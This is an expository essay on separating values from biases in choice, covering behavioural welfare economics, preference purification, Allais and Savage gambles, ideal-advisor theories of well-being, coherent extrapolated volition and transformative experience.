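Even if experiments clearly confirmed the value theory, they would not separate values from biases. In these experiments, researchers infer how much an animal values each juice from its choices, then look for neurons that follow the inferred value. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers* (2022) applies this approach to biases themselves, but someone must first decide which influences on choice count as biases. Hayden and Niv call this difficulty the neuroeconomic relativity problem. To show that a neuron represents value rather than mere preference, researchers would need a case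 where the two differ, but they can't recognise one because they have no measure of value apart from preference. For example, neurons that respond strongly to cake in the evening could belong to someone who values cake and chooses it rationally, or to someone who values fruit but is about to give in.

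## Arguments over whether inconsistent choices conceal true preferences

Behavioural welfare economists judge policies by how well off they leave people, while accepting that people often choose inconsistently. They rely on the normative assumption that a person who reasoned without error would have one consistent set of preferences, unaffected by irrelevant features of the situation. If so, someone who eats cake in the evening and wishes in the morning that they had eaten fruit has a true preference between the two, and an economist can try to work out what it is. Critics mainly reply that in many such cases no true preference exists.

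### How economists purify preferences

One of Thaler and Sunstein's best-known examples is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so she can't just give customers what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on how she arranges the food. Thaler and Sunstein advise her to choose the arrangement that leaves customers best off by their own judgement. Infante and colleagues point out that this works only if customers' purified judgements do not depend on the display. Otherwise, the director's standard would change whenever she rearranged the food. They find that Thaler and Sunstein rely on this assumption throughout and never defend it.

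Other economists use calculation to remove what they consider biases from preferences. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a method for professionals who must decide on someone else's behalf, such as a doctor with an unconscious patient. Suppose the patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, and the answers conflict with expected utility theory. The doctor first fits prospect theory to the answers to estimate the patient's utilities, the extra weight the patient puts on losses, and the weight each probability carries in the patient's choices. She then treats the loss and probability weighting as biases, removes them, and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

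Savage's four gambles show what such a correction does. Suppose that winning nothing has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of 2. Prospect theory then gives each gamble the value

w(chance of at least $500,000) × 1 + w(chance of $2,500,000) × (2 − 1).

To keep the arithmetic easy, let w(p) be p². The correction replaces p² with p.

| | Chance of at least $500,000 | Chance of $2,500,000 | Value with w(p) = p² | Value after correction |
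|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0000 | 1.00 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0200 | 0.20 |

The correction changes this person's choices from Gambles 1 and 4, which Savage also picked over lunch, to Gambles 2 and 4. Savage changed his second choice instead, ending with Gambles 1 and 3. The method could have produced his pair with a different weighting function, but it does not use any information about which of the two original choices the person would rather keep.

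Infante and colleagues question whether people who answer Allais's questions are making an error. These people have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly, so they are not mistaking a 1% chance for a larger one. They behave as if they had false beliefs about the odds only when compared with someone who calculates expected utilities, and hardly anyone chooses that way. Expected utility theory is a fair approximation to what people choose, but it does not describe how they decide. Bleichrodt and his colleagues acknowledged that the existence of true underlying preferences was controversial, but defended the assumption as the best available when someone has to decide quickly with poor data.

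### A rule that gives no ranking when choices conflict

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious approach, which separates a person's options from the "ancillary conditions" of the choice, such as the position of the cake on the counter. Under their rule, x is better for a person than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available (Thoma 2020, *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*). If the person chooses x under some conditions and y under others, the economist leaves the two unranked.

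Each student in the mug experiment had only one role, but a hypothetical student with both median valuations would take the money as a chooser whenever it exceeded $3.12, and as a seller would keep the mug unless offered more than $7.12. She would end up with the mug in either role at $2 and with the money in either role at $10, so under Bernheim and Rangel's rule the mug is better for her than $2 and worse than $10. At $5 she would take the money as a chooser but keep the mug as a seller, so the rule gives no ranking at that price or any other between $3.12 and $7.12.

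An economist could close the gap by discarding one set of choices, but Bernheim allows this only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information they had, and chose differently as a result. An energy customer who misreads a tariff meets both conditions. The student does not, because in either role she knows what a mug is and what $5 is. If an economist discarded her selling price anyway, the answer of $3.12 would be precise only because of that decision.

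The rule is also more lenient than expected utility theory. Someone who always takes Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 has never reversed a choice between the same two gambles, so the rule allows both choices. If the person switches to Gamble 3 on seeing the numbered tickets, the rule no longer ranks Gambles 3 and 4, but it still ranks Gamble 1 above Gamble 2.

### Would a flawless reasoner choose consistently?

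Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who use it attribute bad information, miscalculation and failures to carry out decisions to the shell, and try to work out what the agent inside wants. Infante and colleagues trace the objection to Kahneman, who complained that such models explain departures from rational choice psychologically but take rational choice itself for granted, even though consistent choices need a psychological explanation too.

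Their main argument is a thought experiment about an ordinary man, Joe, who likes both cake and fruit and will pay slightly more for whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every publicly available fact. By Thaler and Sunstein's definition, Joe truly prefers whatever SuperReasoner would pick. The question is whether SuperReasoner's choice would also depend on where the cake is.

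He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could decide from these facts if there were a correct formula for combining them, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument in economics or decision theory that one exists. Suppose his reasons do not settle the choice. He is still drawn, like Joe, to whatever is at the front. If he gives in, he makes no mistake in logic, overlooks no fact and shows no weakness of will. He can therefore reason perfectly and still choose cake one day and fruit another because somebody rearranged the counter.

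A defender of purification might argue that a rational person must have a complete ranking, so the display could not affect the choice. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a preference between cake and fruit and stick to it. Thoma takes this possibility seriously because inconsistent choices can expose someone to a money pump. But she agrees with the critics that it does not help the economist. If SuperReasoner's pick is arbitrary, nobody can work it out from Joe's attitudes, and Joe can hardly be said to have had that preference all along.

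Defenders of the inner agent could also identify it with System 2, which is slow, deliberate thinking, and identify the shell with System 1, which is fast and automatic. Infante and colleagues reply that deliberate thinking evolved later, apparently to help automatic thinking when it runs into difficulty, and that there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself. They accept that a two-system model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, but doubt that it suits everyday inconsistencies.

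Infante and colleagues' concession about the energy customers limits the argument to choices with no independent ranking of the options, which still cover much of what people care about. *Permissible preference purification* (2023) attributes to the critics the strong claim that, for these choices, nobody could justify assuming that true preferences never depend on context, because at least sometimes they do.

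Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version of the doctor's calculation. An economist modelling unemployment may need every worker to have one home, and so assign a single address to people who have two or none. This makes the data usable, but nobody thinks it shows where those people really live. Similarly, a doctor could reconcile a patient's conflicting answers to reach a decision, provided she did not claim to have discovered what the patient truly wanted.

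### Hausman's reply and Joe's regrets

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) discusses purified preferences, which are those that remain once economists have removed the effects of inattention, addiction and similar flaws. He questions the claims that these preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy them. His own position is milder than Thaler and Sunstein's. He defines a preference as a person's overall comparison of two options in light of everything they think relevant. He thinks that satisfying someone's preferences does not by itself make them better off, but that preferences are usually good evidence of what would, and that purified preferences are better evidence.

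In Hausman's central example, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, so an economist can conclude that Joe would rather have the fruit. In Hausman's view, the economist needs only ordinary facts about Joe to reach this conclusion, and doesn't have to imagine a second, rational Joe who has weighed everything up.

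Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that nobody believes in a literal inner agent. They use "inner agent" to mean the assumed ability to form preferences that stay the same in every context, and they think Hausman's example still depends on that ability. In their version, Joe also values small pleasures and thinks people can stick too rigidly to past resolutions. Looking at his waistline in the mirror, he gives health more weight and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, hungry and looking at the cake, he gives pleasure more weight. If he had brought too little money to buy the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman's argument works only if Joe's judgement at the mirror is the correct one.

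Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self may not settle the question, since his answer could also depend on where he is when asked. Hausman's other suggestion, to present the options in an experiment free of bias, has a similar problem. Experimenters can learn which of two options a person prefers by offering a choice between them, or by asking how much money each is worth to the person and comparing the sums. Neither method is obviously biased, yet for some pairs of options they produce systematically different results.

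This reply shows that regret is not enough to identify a true preference, but it depends on Joe regretting whichever option he chose. If he regretted the cake when he looked in the mirror, an hour after lunch and the next time he stood in the cafeteria, and never regretted the fruit, that would be much better evidence for Hausman's conclusion. Infante and colleagues describe a possible person, but how many people resemble him is an empirical question.

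Thoma poses a dilemma for purification. If true preferences are mental states that people already have but fail to act on, then every inconsistent choice is a case of weakness of will, which poorly describes someone who calmly picks Gambles 1 and 4. If true preferences are instead those that people would have under better conditions, it is unclear why satisfying them respects the judgement of people as they actually are.

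### Consistency without an inner agent

One response is that purified preferences are the ones a person ought to have, given what they already care about. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, considers this more plausible than the inner agent. A careful version of the idea relies on structural rationality, which depends on how a person's attitudes fit together, not on the process that produced them. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires taking the fruit and that the choice is up to him, but he intends to take the cake. These attitudes do not fit together. His purified preferences are those of an imaginary Joe whose attitudes do fit together, and who otherwise differs from the real Joe as little as possible.

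An economist who only compares Joe's attitudes with one another does not need to assume a hidden rational agent. However, Joe could become consistent by giving up either the cake or his intention to stay healthy. Each is a single change, so consistency alone does not determine which he should give up. A defender can reply, in the spirit of Hausman, that preferences are only evidence about what is good for Joe, and that other evidence can settle the choice. Health is generally good for people, so on this view the economist should keep Joe's intention to stay healthy.

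The reply is reasonable for Joe but harder to apply to Savage, who could have become consistent by changing his choice in either situation. General knowledge about human welfare doesn't tell us how cautious a person should be with half a million dollars, or whether a student should trust her price as a seller or as a chooser. Thoma adds that an economist who decides between Joe's conflicting choices by appealing to health is no longer simply deferring to Joe. The economist may have good reasons for doing so, but should admit that some of the values are her own.

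Thoma mainly argues that such ties are common because people's desires are vague. Her example is someone looking for a flat who cares about size, commute and nature.

| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium |

If the person always prefers the flat that is better on more of the three features, they prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. Expected utility theory forbids such a cycle. The person could avoid it by deciding exactly how many square metres are worth an extra ten minutes on the train, but they may never have had a view about that. A single desire can cause a similar problem. Suppose someone who wants a tasteful flat sees a long row of flats, each differing from the next by one door handle, that runs from plainly tacky to plainly tasteful. They are indifferent between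 any two neighbours but prefer the last flat to the first. The theory requires a strict preference between neighbours somewhere along the row, and the desire for a tasteful flat doesn't determine where.

Thoma grants for the sake of argument that people ought to follow expected utility theory, and so ought to make their preferences precise. She calls it the precision fallacy to infer from this that there is already a precise fact about what is best for them. Someone who has picked Gambles 1 and 4 can become consistent by being more cautious or less cautious, and Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact about the person determines which is truer to them. She does not claim that every inconsistency comes from vague preferences, but where it does, purification will fail however much data the economist collects.

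She thinks this causes practical problems. An economist may intervene to stop someone wavering between two flats when neither choice goes against the person's interests. Economists also tend to fill the gaps with their own values. Advocates of nudging usually assume that consumers really prefer the healthier option. Methods that remove probability weighting make people's inferred preferences closer to risk-neutral, as in the corrected values for Savage's gambles.

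Thoma's arguments support Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which counts only the choices that stay the same across contexts. Sugden had objected that the rule treats those choices alone as expressing the real person. Thoma replies that it doesn't need this assumption. People start with desires about features such as size and commute, and combine them into a preference when they have to choose. If they always choose the same option, their desires probably favour it clearly. If their choices vary and they have not misunderstood anything, each choice may be an acceptable way of combining desires that are too vague to settle the matter. In that case, leaving the options unranked describes the person accurately. Thoma adds that the approach can still guide policy where people's interests are clear, and cites work on pension plan defaults.

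Savage seemed to find his true preference by thinking when he corrected his own choice, but Dietrich, Staras and Sugden conclude that his reasoning does not support the idea that behavioural scientists can identify and correct errors in other people's choices. Savage had already accepted the axioms and consulted his own taste about the tickets, and someone who did neither would have no reason to arrive at Gamble 3. The philosopher John Broome had doubted whether people can reason their way to consistent preferences, because believing that one's preferences ought to be consistent does not in itself change any of them. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that this doubt does not apply to Savage's reasoning, because he moved from one preference, about the eleven tickets, to another.

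### Which differences between outcomes matter

All these arguments assume that an inconsistency has occurred, which depends on how somebody describes the outcomes. In Allais's problem, a person who wins nothing from Gamble 2 has turned down a certain $500,000. A person who wins nothing from Gamble 4 would probably have won nothing anyway. If the first experience is worse, "nothing, after giving up a sure prize" is a different outcome from "nothing" and can have a lower utility. Call this utility u(0*). Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 now means that

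0.11u(500,000) > 0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.01u(0*),

and preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 still means that

0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(500,000).

The contradiction has gone. For example, both inequalities hold if u(0) is 0, u(500,000) is 1, u(2,500,000) is 1.2 and u(0*) is −2.

Distinguishing between outcomes in this way can make any set of choices look consistent, a problem Broome discussed in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Joe can say that cake at the front of the counter is a different thing from cake at the back. The flat-hunter can say that Flat C chosen over Flat E is a different outcome from Flat C turned down for Flat D, which removes the cycle. If any difference can separate two outcomes, no pattern of choice violates the axioms, so they can't be used to identify errors. Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Regret over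 a lost fortune is probably enough to make two outcomes different under this rule, but the position of a cake probably isn't.

Most people would agree with those two verdicts, but both depend on a judgment about what is worth caring about, which the axioms cannot supply. Infante and colleagues quote the economist Michael Bacharach making a similar point: "For decision theory, there are no unproblematically given 'same things'". Thoma remarks that a restaurant's decor can be an irrelevant influence on what someone orders or part of what makes the meal good. Before calling a choice inconsistent, an economist must decide which differences a sensible person would care about, and this is a large part of what the separation of values from biases was supposed to reveal.

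### Caution as a value, and rules of thumb that work

Even with the outcomes fixed, philosophers disagree about whether Allais's pattern is an error. Lara Buchak defends it in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, a person has an attitude to risk as well as utilities and beliefs about probabilities. Buchak represents this attitude with a function r. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus each successive increase in utility from one outcome to the next best, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that much. A person whose r(p) is p² cares more about what is guaranteed than about small chances of something better. With the utilities used earlier, this function gives the uncorrected values in the table, so the person picks Gambles 1 and 4.

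In Buchak's view, a person who wants good outcomes still has to decide how to balance a secure minimum against the chance of more, and expected utility theory only allows them to take the average. Someone who will face a gamble only once may reasonably care about more than the average. The main argument against her is the money pump, as in Yudkowsky's game with the switch. Thoma finds such arguments the most persuasive case for expected utility theory.

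Bleichrodt and his colleagues can therefore use the same curve as Buchak to describe the same choices. They treat the curve as a bias to remove before deciding for a patient, whereas she treats it as part of what the patient cares about. The two accounts predict the same behaviour, as do the rival explanations of the cake-eater, but a doctor choosing between a safe treatment and a risky one may still have to decide between the accounts.

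The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects consistency as the general test of error. He judges a rule of thumb by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard called ecological rationality. For instance, people who have heard of only one of two cities can guess that it is the larger, and they are often right. On this view, the sellers' high prices for their mugs might come from a habit of asking for more than the least they would accept, which makes sense where buyers haggle. The habit gained them nothing in the experiment, but it is not necessarily a flaw in their thinking.

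A person can also choose inconsistently without doing badly in practice. Infante and colleagues mention a person who never exchanges what they have for anything else. No ranking of goods can explain this behaviour, since what the person ends up with depends on what they started with. But nobody can use a money pump on this person, because they refuse every trade.

Gigerenzer's standard of ecological rationality is clear to apply when success can be measured independently, for example against the population of a city or the size of a bill. When someone chooses a mug or a slice of cake, an observer has to know what the person values before judging whether a habit serves them well. The standard therefore shows that some supposed biases are useful, but it does not provide a way to find out what someone values.

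### The value judgements needed to infer welfare

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) argue that every method of inferring welfare from inconsistent choices relies on the economist's values, which they state as four axioms. These axioms conflict, for example, when someone offers $5 to the student with two prices for her mug.

| Axiom | Meaning | The student at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | What is better for a person must be something they would choose in at least one context, and whatever they choose in every context is better for them | Either the mug or the money could be better |
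| Choice context-independence | The person chooses the same thing in every context | False, since she takes the money as a chooser and keeps the mug as a seller |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for the person is the same in every context | One of the two is better for her in both roles |
| Consumer sovereignty | What is better for the person in a context is whatever they choose there | The money is better for her as a chooser and the mug as a seller |

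Traditional economics assumed that choices do not depend on context, which would allow all four axioms to hold together. If choices do depend on context, the last two axioms contradict each other, and an economist has to give up at least one. Thaler and Sunstein give up consumer sovereignty. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the conflict by ranking options only where choices agree.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the conflict as an impossibility result. It argues that purification needs normative context-independence and that this axiom is hard to justify for people whose choices depend on context. It concludes that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent choices "might be impossible". The "might" is appropriate because the axioms show that an economist cannot respect every choice and also have one stable ranking, not that people lack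 true preferences. In the energy market, for instance, little is lost by giving up consumer sovereignty.

Under a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, economists would defer to a choice only if the person knew what was influencing it. If Joe didn't know that the display affected him, his choice would be open to improvement. An economist could then tell him and see whether he minded, without guessing what a perfect reasoner would eat. But knowledge can't be the whole test, since a smoker may fully understand a craving and still wish not to act on it. Whether Joe minds may also depend on whether he hears about the display at the counter or in front of the mirror.

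Sugden keeps consumer sovereignty and gives up the attempt to rank outcomes. His opportunity criterion, first proposed in 2004, ranks the sets of options people can choose from, and gaining an option without losing any counts as an improvement. A student who can keep her mug or sell it for $5 has more opportunity than one who can only keep it, whatever either would do. The choosers and sellers in the original experiment had the same opportunities, so Sugden does not need to decide which price was the mistake. He addresses his recommendations to citizens who want to be free to choose, including in ways that vary with context, rather than to a planner who wants to improve their lives.

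The criterion cannot compare a person who has only a mug with a person who has only $5, because neither set of options contains the other. It also seems too permissive in the one case where everyone agrees that people are making a mistake. If an energy supplier adds a confusing tariff and keeps the old ones, the change counts as an improvement because customers have gained an option, even if many of them now pay more for the same electricity.

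Thoma does not think the case against purification requires a change as radical as Sugden's, because that case does not defeat Bernheim and Rangel's rule. But she still sees a problem for anyone who, like Bernheim, would correct people's mistakes about means but not about ends. One reason to defer to people is respect for their right to run their own lives, even when they are wrong about what is good for them. Anyone who accepts that reason needs to explain why it is not also a reason to defer to a customer who insists on the wrong tariff.

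## Defining values as what a person would want after ideal reflection

Infante and colleagues' SuperReasoner could reason perfectly and still choose cake or fruit depending on which was at the front, because his reasons did not determine a ranking. Some philosophers defend a version of the view that values are separable from biases that requires neither a hidden ranking nor an inner rational agent who holds it. They define a person's values as whatever the person would want if they were fully informed and reasoned well.

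Under this definition, people can be wrong about their ends as well as their means. A desire is a mistake if it would disappear under good conditions for reflection, or if a better-informed version of the person would disown it. Values would then be separable from biases in principle, although an observer would still need assumptions to work out what anyone would want. Values would also be stable in the sense that further reflection would not change them.

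### Brandt's test and Railton's advisor

Richard Brandt gave a detailed version of this definition in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In his test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. According to *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988), these facts include what the science of the day accepts, what public evidence supports, and the principles of logic. Brandt also ruled out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, reward, punishment and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in value judgements (Sennett, *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*).

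A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, and irrational if it would not survive. Brandt applied the test to intrinsic desires, which a person would keep even after putting all the consequences out of mind. For example, a student who wants $7 for a mug she has just received could dwell on the fact that she did not own it ten minutes ago and could easily buy another. If her dread of losing the mug fades, it was a bias, but if it persists, Brandt has to count her desire to keep the mug as rational.

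Brandt accepted that some desires, firmly learned at an early age, would resist any amount of information, and he classed them as rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends may know exactly why and still want to drink. Sennett suggests a third class, non-rational desires, which information does not affect. This fits ordinary speech better, but it leaves open whether some of the most stubborn influences on behaviour are values or biases, and the answer matters a great deal in those cases.

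Peter Railton's 1986 version handles the alcoholic better. Railton identifies a person's good with what a fully informed and error-free version of them would want the actual person to want or pursue. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without realising it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, even if he still craved milk. Similarly, the alcoholic's informed self can want him to stay sober even if no fact would cure his craving for alcohol. An informed self can also plan around a bias. The cake-eater's informed self, knowing that she gives in every evening, might want her to keep no cake in the house.

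Loeb (1995) thinks that Railton explains better than Brandt why informed desires should be an improvement, but only by idealising so much that he undermines his own internalism, the requirement that a person's good be able to motivate that person. Loeb also objects that both theories depend only on what information would cause someone to want. For instance, a trainee surgeon who pictures the incisions vividly enough may lose all desire to operate. Her picture is accurate, but it is hard to say what error it corrected.

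### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea from one person to humanity and proposed it as a goal for a superintelligent AI. In his simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. For harder questions, the AI would have to work out what people would want under several conditions at once.

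| Condition | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Facts the person lacks | Fred asks for box B |
| Thought faster | More time or intelligence | A week's thought turns an elaborate plan for reaching a banana into a simple one |
| Were more the people we wished we were | The person's own ideals | Fred gives up a plan that came from hatred |
| Had grown up farther together | The influence of other people | People argue and learn from one another instead of deciding alone in a padded cell |
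| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | A say in which desires count | Fred excludes a desire that he does not want counted |

A person's ideals matter most when separating their values from their biases. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. Few would disagree, but the method puts Fred's wish to be a certain sort of person ahead of his wish to kill. The same method could remove compassion from the values of a man who was ashamed of being soft-hearted.

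Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of what a person would want. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the result contradicts itself, as when the person would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, he weighs how strong and clear they are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He imagines that our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. This may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone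 from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the system should leave the options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should suspend itself, shut down or call a programmer rather than guess.

Two days after working this out, Yudkowsky revised part of it because he worried that requiring compromise from the start would make the programmers' first choices too hard to undo. He therefore treated the rules about agreement as optional, and coherent extrapolated volition as a way to ask humanity what procedure it would want instead. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes superposing humanity's possible reflective equilibria and choosing whatever has the most coherent support among them. A reflective equilibrium is a state in which someone's principles and judgements about particular cases fit together,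 so that more thought changes neither. Since he speaks of equilibria in the plural, the proposal does not depend on everyone reaching the same one.

### Could one mind compare very different lives?

An ideal advisor has to know what each possible life would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by Gwern, reconstructs his argument. An advisor who has not lived a life may lack knowledge that only experience gives. If she lives all the lives in turn and remembers them, she reaches the later ones with centuries of memories, and can hardly learn what falling in love is like for someone who has never done it before. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she will judge each from the inside, and her judgements may conflict. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as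 saying that the limitations these theories remove are part of what makes people able to value things as they do.

Rosati (1995) raises a related difficulty, which Norlin (1995) illustrates in a review of her paper with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that people have to care what such an advisor wants for them. The advisor needs empathy to understand how much it hurts people when someone lists their faults, but a person without empathy may be unmoved by her advice. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the pie that a chocolate-obsessed version of themselves would choose.

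Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to theories that require all the information there is, but not to a theory that requires only what the particular person is capable of knowing. According to Gwern's post, Stephen Campbell thinks that comparisons of lives can be accurate without being precise, and Anton Tupa thinks that an advisor could know the facts about a life without adopting its point of view. Rosati also objects that these theories identify people with their current motives and so cannot help someone who wants to become a different kind of person. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those motives include a person's ideals.

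Some comparisons are still easy. A commenter on the post had no difficulty ranking a day spent reading a good book above a day spent being beaten up by angry baboons. The reply was that anyone can see that some computer programs will halt, yet Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell for every program. Both points seem right. Sobel and Rosati give good reasons to doubt that an advisor could rank every possible life, but those reasons don't apply to comparisons as easy as the commenter's.

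### Why these conditions and not others?

Velleman finds Brandt's procedure underspecified, because the same facts can affect someone differently depending on how they are represented. A man deciding whether to eat veal could read a table of figures about farming, watch a film shot in a slaughterhouse, or look at photographs of a family dinner. All three might be accurate yet leave him wanting different things. Telling him to represent the facts as vividly as possible does not help him choose between the film and the photographs. Someone who prefers the film because it does justice to the calves is making a value judgement, which Brandt designed his procedure to exclude. Brandt could require the man to see every accurate representation, but then their order and the number of repetitions might affect what he wants.

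In a 2005 passage that appears in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, David Enoch asked a more basic question: if things are good for Joe only because he wants them, why should the wants of a calm, well-informed Joe count for more than those of a hungry Joe? People make sure that a watch's battery is charged because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch with a flat battery may be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would be no point in changing the battery. Someone who believed that value is independent of desire could say that calm people are better at recognising it, but on the theories in question there is nothing independent to recognise.

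One reply is that desires are about things. Fred wants the diamond, so correcting his belief about the boxes serves a desire he already has. This answer is good when idealisation only supplies facts about how to get what someone wants. It does not explain why an advisor should be calm or empathetic, or why Fred's ideals should overrule his hatred.

A comparison with colour suggests another reply. Norlin describes the standard account, in which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Nobody thinks daylight is a pointless idealisation, even if being yellow is just looking yellow in daylight. But people agree on judging colour in daylight, whereas they don't agree on whether to judge a cake before or after lunch.

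Sobel had criticised full-information theories, but he defended idealisation against Enoch, who replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked the different roles it can play. The central idea of subjectivism is that a person's good depends on their own attitudes. Dorsey thinks this idea itself requires some idealising, though not the kind most subjectivists have in mind.

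### Two sound arguments in opposite orders

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even if everyone agreed to idealise, reasonable ways of reflecting could lead the same person to different values. A small model shows how. Maya is a widow with two comfortably off children, and she is writing her will. She has three commitments, which she holds with different strengths:

- help whoever the money would help most (5)
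- put family first (4)
- don't let luck of birth decide how well people live (3)

Maya hears two sound arguments. The charity argument shows that her money would do far more for poor strangers than for her children, so she cannot both help most and put family first. The luck argument shows that a large inheritance would give her children an advantage through luck of birth, so she cannot both put family first and oppose such luck. Whenever she discovers a conflict, she gives up the commitment she holds less strongly. The other gains 3 points because she has now thought it through and begun to plan around it.

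| | Charity argument first | Luck argument first |
|---|---|---|
| After one argument | Helping most (5) beats family (4) and rises to 8 | Family (4) beats opposing luck (3) and rises to 7 |
| After both | No further conflict, since she has already given up putting family first | Family (7) beats helping most (5) and rises to 10 |
| Her will | Everything to charity | Everything to her children |

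Reconsidering her decisions would not lead Maya to change either will. If she has chosen her children, she could consider taking back both commitments she gave up, but their combined strength is 8 against 10. If she has chosen charity, the commitments she still holds have a combined strength of 11 against 4.

The paths converge if prevailing in a conflict does not make a commitment stronger. In that case, if Maya hears the luck argument first, she stops opposing luck. When she then hears the charity argument, she stops putting family first, and on review she finds that she can oppose luck again because nothing now conflicts with doing so. She leaves everything to charity whichever argument she hears first. More generally, Maya's paths are sure to meet only if the strength of her commitments does not depend on the path she takes, she can reopen earlier decisions, and on every path she settles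 conflicts by the same rule and eventually hears the same arguments.

A defender of ideal reflection could call the extra 3 points a bias and remove them. They might well be a bias, but people also learn what they care about by taking a position and finding out whether they can live with it, and thinking something through presumably makes people more confident of it at least sometimes. We can't decide whether Maya's growing confidence is a bias unless we already know what good reflection looks like.

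Carlsmith doubts that Maya's own attitudes can determine which reflection procedure is right. If the right procedure is the one she currently favours, she may be torn between several, or favour one she would later regret. If it is the one she would favour after ideal reflection, the definition is circular. It could also admit brainwashing, since someone brainwashed into new values would probably approve of the process. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a better way to live. Even if she knew all this in advance, she would still have to decide whether an ideal version of herself would read the book.

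### Values that change with experience

Ordinary life can also change what people value. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. One of her main examples is having a child. A childless woman can read about parenthood and question her friends, but in Paul's view she cannot know beforehand what having her own child will be like. If she has one, she may come to love a life that she would now turn down. A full-information theory relies on what she would want if she knew what motherhood is like, but gaining that knowledge may also give her a mother's values.

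Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that someone in this position give weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. In a simplified form, the worth of an option is a weighted sum:

worth = (past weight × past value) + (present weight × present value) + (future weight × future value).

Suppose that at twenty the woman rated having a child at 10 and not having one at 2. She now rates having a child at 4 and not having one at 7. She will later rate her life at 9 if she has a child and at 7 if she doesn't.

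| Weights (past, present, future) | Having a child | Not having a child | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | No child |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | No child |
| 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 7.75 | 7.0 | Child |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 7.2 | 6.0 | Child |

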